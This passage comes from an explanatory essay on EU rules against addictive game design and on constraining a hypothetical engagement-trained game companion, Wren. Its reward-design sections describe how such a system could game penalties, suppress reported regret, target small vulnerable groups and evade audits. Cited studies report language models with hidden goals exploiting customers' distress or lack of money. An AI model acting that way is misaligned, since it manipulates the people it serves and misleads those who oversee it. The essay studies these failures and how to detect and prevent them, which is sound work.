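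The objection has become stronger since June 2026, when PEGI began to rate games with paid random items at 16 or above. Petrov points out that on the industry's reading, the rating a game receives for selling loot boxes would bar it from selling them. The publisher would then have to remove the loot boxes or seek an 18 rating, which would shut out teenagers who could have played without buying any. Parliament could fix this fairly easily, for example by relying on the share of players who are minors and treating the rating as weak evidence.

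Ilkka Paananen, the head of Supercell, which makes *Clash of Clans*, says in a statement reported in Mobilegamer.biz's *Supercell and King bosses warn EU’s Digital Fairness Act could hurt players* (2026) that about 95% of Supercell's monthly players pay nothing, and that making it harder for the rest to pay will mean fewer free games for everyone. He has a fair point that a small share of players funds the free games. But adults could still buy nearly everything they can buy now, so the size of the loss depends on how much of the income comes from minors and from adults who would use the off switch. The case for the rules is stronger the more a company depends on either group.

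Paananen also argues that any euro price for an in-game item would be a guess, because players buy the currency at different prices through bundles and offers. Under the draft, companies would calculate the price without bulk bonuses or promotions. Suppose €10 normally buys 1,000 gems, and a promotion adds 200 more. A 600-gem item would be priced at €6, although a player who used the promotion paid only €5 for those gems. Paananen is right that the price would be wrong for her, but she would still learn much more from it than from "600 gems", and because it is too high, it would tend to make her more careful.

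Todd Green, the president of King, expects companies to struggle to tell whether ordinary progression features fall within the rules. He has a point about "pay-to-progress", since almost anything a player buys in a puzzle game helps them progress. Petrov relays a similar question from the trade site Game Developer about how a game with both adult and teenage players should treat purchases needed to advance. Germany's industry association objects that the same bans would apply to 6-year-olds and 17-year-olds. Ukie, the British trade body, prefers to leave these decisions to parents, but this is less persuasive because Xiao found that the labels parents rely on are not reliable enough.

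### Does an off switch leave the work to players?

Other critics think the proposal is too weak. The European consumer organization BEUC welcomed it, but its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) had asked for a complete ban on paid virtual currencies, paid loot boxes and pay-to-win purchases, for adults as well as children. According to the newsletter article *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report*, the European Parliament had called for a ban on the most harmful addictive practices and for companies to switch off the others by default for minors.

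Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the digital rights group EDRi, objects mainly to Article 17. She argues that an off switch makes people responsible for protecting themselves against features that companies design, test and profit from. The Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. She expects the switches to end up like cookie banners, with confusing settings that annoy people until somebody proposes weakening the law.

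The default matters because most people never change their settings. Suppose a game has 100,000 players, of whom 70,000 like having a streak and 30,000 would be better off without one, and only one in ten ever changes the setting. With streaks on by default, 27,000 players keep a streak they would be better off without, and with streaks off, 63,000 miss one they would have liked. Judged only by the number of players affected, the Commission's choice is better. But missing a streak is a small loss, while feeling compelled to open a game every day for a year may not be, so the better default depends on how much worse that compulsion is. A studio could avoid much of the problem by asking all players once, in neutral words, whether they want streaks when they start the game.

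Domínguez de Olazábal also cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features off by default. These respondents already favoured regulation, so the figure is weak evidence of what players in general want. More surprisingly, over 40% of them did not choose this option.

The players who most need an off switch for streaks are likely to benefit least from it, because the people who use it will tend to be those who notice that a streak is affecting them and have enough self-control to act. Players who have the most trouble stopping may also be the most reluctant to give up a 300-day streak. The switch would help them more if they could use it without losing what the streak had earned them.

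The switch also changes the data from experiments on streaks, because players who dislike streaks turn them off, leaving only players who kept them on. A studio that tests a harsher rule on these players will see fewer complaints and departures than before, and may conclude that the rule is harmless.

A system that loses one of its tools may substitute another. If a player turns off streaks, a live operations system that is still rewarded for her return can send her more offers that expire the same night. Something similar happened in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, where filtering out lies led the model to discourage bookings instead. Article 29 of the proposal would forbid any conduct that undermines compliance with the new rules, including through the design of an interface. The courts would have to decide whether that covers a substitute that a system found by itself and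 no employee knew about.

The rules on targeting have a similar weakness. Article 13 would forbid personalized prices based on profiling when they are reasonably likely to cause harm, but only if the company knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Companies wouldn't have to collect extra data to find out. A spending predictor can rank problem gamblers highly without labelling them as such, so a company that used it to set discounts could truthfully say that it didn't know which customers were problem gamblers. The broader ban in Article 10 might still apply, because it doesn't require the company to know. But a regulator would first need the company's records of who received what to discover that a small group of players was getting different treatment.

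## Writing limits into the reward and testing the result

A studio can restrict a system when it writes the reward, then test how the trained system treats different people. This lets it check whether the system treats a small group of players differently without waiting for a regulator to find out. Suppose the studio is building Wren, a companion in a fantasy role-playing game that chats with players, suggests quests, and sells items and loot boxes. Wren's reward depends on minutes played and money spent. Under the studio's ethical rules, Wren may not give different players different odds or push anyone into ruinous spending. Players shouldn't regret the time they spent playing, and no group should suffer so that others can have more fun. A learning system can follow these rules only once the studio has turned them into conditions on the system's actions or reward.

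### Four kinds of limit

Let E(π) be the average reward per player that a policy π earns from minutes and spending, and let H(π) be the average harm that the studio measures.

| Limit | What training maximizes | How the system can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Removed action | E(π), using only policies that never personalize odds | It personalizes something else |
| Hard bound | E(π), with each player's spending at or below $100 a month | It brings more players up to $100 |
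| Penalty | E(π) − λH(π) | It lowers the measured harm but not the real harm |
| Limit for each group | E(π), with H_g(π) ≤ h in every group g | It harms people who are a small part of every group |

Removing an action is the firmest of these limits, because no gain in engagement can outweigh it. But another action may have much the same effect. Suppose the game shows everyone the same published odds and sells two $2 boxes, one with a 1% chance of a rare item and one with a 2% chance. If Wren recommends the worse box to players who would buy anyway and the better one to everyone else, it has personalized the odds again. The studio could prevent this by having Wren recommend the same boxes to everyone.

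Removing things Wren might say is harder, since nobody can list them all. Chen and Hiniker offer a starting point. They use the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to build and tend relationships, at the user's expense. Their examples include companions that claim to need the user's care. A studio could filter out such claims, but Williams and colleagues found that filters led their model to manipulate more subtly.

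A spending cap limits the harm to any one player but doesn't make Wren less pushy. If a big spender reaches the $100 cap on the tenth of the month, further offers to her earn Wren no reward, so it does better by targeting players who have spent only $20. Wren may also steer her towards anything the cap doesn't count, such as watching advertisements.

With a penalty, the studio has to choose a weight for harm, λ, and the reward is the minutes played minus λ times the minutes the player regrets. Suppose ordinary conversation keeps a player for 30 minutes a day, of which she regrets 3, while ending every reply on a cliffhanger keeps her for 40, of which she regrets 11. If λ is 1, cliffhangers score 29 and ordinary conversation scores 27. If λ is 2, ordinary conversation scores higher, 24 to 18. But if players report only half of the minutes they regret, a λ of 2 gives cliffhangers 29 and ordinary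 conversation 27 again, and Wren learns to use cliffhangers. Wren could even cause the underreporting, for example by telling players, just before the survey appears, what a lovely evening it was. Limiting how strongly training optimizes the reward, as Meta did with its 65% ceiling, may slow this kind of exploitation but doesn't correct the measurement.

With a penalty on average harm, a system can also raise its reward by harming a few people. Suppose a new habit of Wren's adds one minute a day for 98% of players, who don't regret it, and 30 minutes for the other 2%, who regret all 30. Average playing time rises by 1.58 minutes a day and average regretted time by 0.6, so with λ at 2 the score still rises by 0.38.

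A limit of five regretted minutes a day in each group would rule this out if the 2% counted as a group. If the studio divides players only by age and the 2% are spread evenly across ages, every group averages 0.6 minutes and passes. The studio could instead limit average harm among the worst-affected 2% of players. This needs no group labels, although some people will seem badly affected only because the measurements are noisy. Either way, the studio has to keep counting players who quit, or Wren could meet the limit by driving away the people it harms.

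Training can enforce a group limit by giving each group its own penalty weight and repeatedly adjusting it:

λ_g ← max(0, λ_g + η(H_g − h))

Here η sets the size of each adjustment. A group's weight rises when its harm exceeds h and falls when its harm is below h, so the studio chooses how much harm it will accept and doesn't have to guess the weight.

### No reward after a goodbye

Wren's reward for conversation should stop when the player says goodbye. If she says it in turn g, and turn t of the conversation lasts mₜ seconds, the reward is

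m₁ + m₂ + … + m_g

and everything after turn g counts for nothing. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the "one more thing" reply kept people 82 seconds longer than a neutral one. From a player who says goodbye once a day, a system rewarded for all conversation would gain 41 minutes a month by using it. Under the goodbye rule it gains nothing.

The studio loses little useful information by following this rule. A player who has said goodbye has stated what she wants, and enjoyment didn't explain why people in the experiment stayed. Vecchione and colleagues point out that conversations between people also have natural stopping points. If a player remembers something else she wanted to say, Wren can still answer, but it doesn't get credit for the extra time.

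The rule may also make commercial sense. One person Vecchione and colleagues interviewed had learned about manipulative goodbyes and was starting to move away from apps whose characters use them.

Detecting a goodbye is fairly easy. De Freitas and colleagues searched conversations for 60 common goodbyes, including abbreviations such as "gtg", and found the method accurate when they checked a sample by hand. However, most conversations contained no goodbye, so the rule would miss many endings.

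It also leaves Wren other ways to earn reward. Wren could delay the goodbye by ending every reply with a question, or promise to reveal a secret tomorrow and collect the reward for the player's return. To prevent such promises, the studio would have to forbid them or stop rewarding next-day visits. Pleading with a departing player would earn no reward, but it wouldn't be penalized either, so Wren may keep doing it because characters in fiction do. A small penalty for asking the player to stay would fix that.

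### Penalizing changes in what players want

Wren could follow all these rules and still change what a player wants, as the collecting events did when they made a player want to complete the set. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose predicting such changes before a system is released and penalizing the system for them. They write about software that recommends items, such as videos in a feed, but a studio could apply the idea to events in a game.

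The studio would start with records of what earlier systems showed players and what the players chose. It would use them to train a model that infers people's preferences and predicts how further items will change them. It would then run the new system on simulated players and compare their preferences with a baseline, meaning a course of change that it considers acceptable. Carroll and colleagues use two baselines, which are the preferences a person started with and the ones she would have developed if the software had picked items at random. Training maximizes the expected sum, over all time steps, of

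uₜ·xₜ + ν₁(u₀·xₜ) + ν₂(vₜ·xₜ)

Here xₜ is the item she chooses and uₜ describes her current preferences, so the first term is her actual engagement. The other terms measure how much the same item would have engaged her if she still had her initial preferences, u₀, or had the preferences she would have developed under random recommendations, vₜ. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much these two baselines count. Apart from scaling, this is the same as subtracting a penalty for the gap between her actual engagement and each baseline.

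In the earlier example, daily collecting events led to 35 minutes of play a day and ordinary events to 30. The player with her original tastes would have played a collecting event for 25 minutes and an ordinary one for 30. If the studio uses only the first baseline, collecting events score 35 + 25ν₁ and ordinary events score 30 + 30ν₁, so the system chooses ordinary events when ν₁ is above 1.

Carroll and colleagues tested their method on simulated people who engaged more when their tastes drifted in ways that made their choices easier to predict. The table shows total engagement over ten steps, judged by each set of preferences. The penalized system gave all three terms equal weight.

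| Preferences used to judge the items | Short-sighted, no penalty | Far-sighted, no penalty | Far-sighted, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum, as reported | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The far-sighted system without a penalty got the most engagement, but it did so by leading people to items they would not have valued at all under their original preferences. The penalty largely prevented this. Carroll and colleagues describe engagement with the penalty as slightly lower, but it was 30% lower than without the penalty and about 8% lower than with the short-sighted system.

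Those results assume that the designers know people's true preferences. When the researchers trained the systems on a model of preferences learned from past choices, the penalty still worked, with a true total of 15.52 compared with 3.36 for the unpenalized system. The learned model ranked the two systems correctly, but it put the unpenalized system's total at 7.17, more than twice the true value.

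The simulation was set up so that changing people's preferences would increase the system's reward, and real preferences may be much harder to infer. Choosing the baseline is also a value judgement. Using initial preferences would penalize Wren for helping a shy player discover that she enjoys poetry, and Carroll and colleagues don't want a system that tries to keep people's tastes fixed. Random recommendations are a sensible baseline for a list of events, but random replies from a companion would be nonsense. A better baseline for Wren might be the same character before engagement training. Even that would be too lenient if the rest of the game were full of streaks and countdowns, because the habits they create would count as normal.

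The method also misses manipulation that does not change a player's preferences. If a player already had a gambling problem when she met Wren, selling her loot boxes might not change what she wants.

### Testing the trained system

Since every limit leaves gaps, the studio has to test what Wren does. It can start by using the logs to count how often Wren takes each action in each situation. Suppose Wren makes a shop offer in 4% of all replies but in 11% of replies to players who have just said they are lonely. The difference is a reason for suspicion but not proof, because lonely players may chat more at night, when the shop has its sales.

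The next step is to change only the sign that a user is susceptible and compare the responses. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 language models acting as customer service assistants. In one case, an airline customer had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. The researchers recorded which option each model recommended, then gave it a hidden instruction to promote the other one. Each customer message came in two versions that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." Two other language models judged whether the reply used that sentence as a reason or as pressure for the customer to take the promoted option, decide at once or stop asking others.

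To isolate targeting, they calculated

(rate with goal − rate without goal)ᵥ − (rate with goal − rate without goal)꜀

where v marks the vulnerable version of the message and c the control. A studio could replace "with goal" and "without goal" with "after engagement training" and "before". If Wren used the player's situation in 14% of replies to vulnerable messages after training and 2% before, and in 5% and 1% of replies to the controls, the targeting effect would be 12 − 4 = 8 percentage points.

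In the study, 14 of the 15 models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 of them used customers' distress or lack of money to do so. Among the nine models with downloadable weights, the targeting effect was 10.4 points for lack of money and 6.7 for distress. When the researchers told these models to hide the goal and sound neutral, the effect for distress disappeared, but the effect for lack of money was still 10.2 points. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the goal in at most 2.1% of replies, which shows that a model can resist such instructions. The customers were invented and sent one message each. A player's susceptibility may show only over weeks of purchases and late-night play, so the studio should also replay whole histories with those details changed.

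It should then report the results for each group, allowing for errors in its detector. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors that distinguished exploitative sales talk from other sales talk with 83% accuracy when they could read both the customer's message and the reply. But in tests on models with downloadable weights, detectors missed 15% to 29% of exploitative replies to vulnerable customers and 8% to 16% of those to controls, perhaps because comforting and exploitative replies share many words. If a detector misses a quarter of the exploitation of vulnerable players and a tenth of the exploitation of other players, and the true rates are 12% and 10%, the measured rate will be 9% for both groups, hiding the difference.

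Some harm builds up too slowly for any of these steps to catch. The studio should keep a randomly chosen group of players who, for a year or more, get a version of Wren without engagement training. Suppose the trained version turns another 2% of players into heavy users who each play two more hours a day. Average playing time would rise by only 2.4 minutes a day. But if 1% of players are heavy users without the training, a group of 10,000 would contain about 100 of them, while a group of the same size with the trained version would contain about 300, a gap far too large to be chance. The group without engagement training also supplies the baseline for judging changes in preferences. A studio with only a few thousand players can't detect effects this way, but it can still inspect its logs and run the paired messages.

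Finally, the studio should ask players in both groups, the next morning and again months later, whether they regret the time or money they spent. Anderson and colleagues argue that tests of single sessions miss harm from many small nudges, and recommend following people over time. The studio has to ask people who quit as well. If a tenth of players have regrets but only 20% of those answer the survey, compared with 40% of everyone else, measured regret will be about 5%, half the true rate. At least one of the questions should stay out of Wren's reward, so that Wren isn't directly rewarded for improving the answers. A player whose tastes Wren has changed may honestly report no regret, but the comparison with the untreated group is still useful in that case.

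### What a random sample misses

People eventually have to read what Wren wrote. Suppose Wren targets 2% of players, and auditors read one conversation from each of 100 randomly chosen players. On average, two of those conversations will be with targeted players, but the chance that none will be is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The auditors would need to read 149 conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one.

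If Wren manipulates these players in only one conversation in ten, the auditors are much more likely to miss it. The sample then contains 0.2 manipulative conversations on average, and the auditors find none 82% of the time.

Oversampling means reading more conversations from players who are more likely to be targets. Suppose the studio flags the 10% of players with the steepest rises in playing time, night-time purchases or refund requests, and this group includes four-fifths of the targeted players. Targeted players then make up 16% of the flagged group. The auditors read 50 conversations from this group and 50 from everyone else.

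| | 100 at random | 50 flagged and 50 others |
|---|---|---|
| Expected conversations with targeted players | 2 | 8.2 |
| Chance of none | 13% | 0.01% |
| Chance of no manipulative conversation, if one in ten is manipulative | 82% | 44% |

If the auditors read 200 flagged conversations instead of 50, the last figure falls to about 4%.

The auditors have to correct for the oversampling when they estimate how common manipulation is. If they find it in 8 of the 50 flagged conversations and none of the others, the raw rate is 8%, but the estimate for all players is 0.1 × 16% + 0.9 × 0%, or 1.6%.

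Oversampling doesn't help with the fifth of targeted players whom the flag misses, or with manipulation that the auditors don't recognize. The flag also produces a list of players who seem unable to stop, which a system rewarded for revenue could exploit, so the studio should keep the list where Wren and the sales team can't access it.

### Benchmarks for manipulation

A studio that rents a language model might try to save effort by choosing one that does well on a public test. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts written to provoke dark patterns. On average, 48% of the replies contained the pattern that the prompt was meant to provoke. The most common was "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing it, at 79%, followed by "user retention" at 77%. Sycophancy was the least common at 13%.

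These figures describe models from 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they are weak evidence about current ones. The category names can also mislead. Kran and colleagues measured user retention by whether a single reply tried to create a sense of friendship, and didn't test whether anyone stayed longer. They also treat it as a dark pattern when a chatbot presents itself as a person. Wren would score badly in both categories just by playing a friendly character in a fantasy world.

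*CogManip* (Yue, Yan et al., June 2026) tested newer models in longer conversations. Thirteen models each held 1,000 four-turn conversations with a simulated user, and a judge scored them from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 all averaged more than 30 out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored significantly lower than these four, although it is about as capable.

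The test makes manipulation hard to avoid by giving each model a hidden target and a description of the user's weaknesses, and telling it to use both. The judge, GPT-4o, is told not to give zeros lightly. Its scores correlated at only 0.459 with those of human annotators, so the two shared about a fifth of their variation. GPT-4o also plays the user, with instructions to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the model targets a weakness. These instructions partly produce the finding that more manipulation went with less resistance.

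In a side experiment, Yue and colleagues changed the hidden target. DeepSeek-V3.2's score for creating dependence rose by 0.7 points when they told it to pursue goals such as prolonging the conversation, and fell by 1.4 when they told it to respect the user's autonomy. Neither instruction made GPT-5.4's simulated users noticeably more or less resistant. A studio that rewrites Wren's instructions should therefore run the test again, because a score from one set of instructions may not hold for another.

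However, counting manipulative phrases may not predict how a model affects real people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) describe experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, while others read information cards. The model always had a hidden goal, and in one version it was also instructed to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt.

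In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained such a technique when the model had these instructions, compared with 8.8% when it didn't. Both versions changed people's beliefs more than the cards did, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. A studio that cut manipulative phrases by two-thirds could therefore find that Wren influenced players just as much. Some of that influence may have been fair argument, since the experiment measured persuasion of every kind. Results in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test on American players may not show how Wren affects Indian ones. Akbulut and colleagues studied single conversations in which strangers' money and invented products were at stake, conditions quite different from a months-long friendship with a game character.

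### When a test penalizes kindness

In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (September 2026), Isley, Gaebler and colleagues reported that common measures of social sycophancy also penalize a receptive tone, one that acknowledges the other person's view even while disagreeing. They used posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Among replies that told the person they were in the wrong, more receptive ones got higher sycophancy scores (r = 0.64).

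To check that tone was the cause, the researchers had a language model rewrite human replies to be more receptive. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the sycophancy scores rose substantially. In a separate experiment, 200 people preferred the receptive versions and thought the person asking would be more likely to listen to them. If a studio put a sycophancy score like this into Wren's penalty, Wren might learn to be curt with players without becoming more honest.

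Isley and colleagues suggest testing for deference directly. They describe the same quarrel once from the user's side and once neutrally, and check whether the model blames the user less in the first version. A score of 0.5 means it makes no difference who tells the story. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, while the older Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. This is the same approach as changing only the signs of susceptibility, and a studio could easily adapt it by having a player complain to Wren about her teammates.

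Telling a model to be more receptive also made it more deferential. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models instead wrote a reply first and then rephrased it without changing the verdict, they became much more receptive and their scores barely changed, at 0.48 and 0.50. Wren could work the same way, first assessing a player's plan and then finding a kind way to give her that assessment.

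The study covers only moral advice. A rented model's good scores also may not carry over to a character that the studio trains further, as Williams and colleagues found with their safety-trained model. The studio therefore has to repeat its tests on each new version of Wren.
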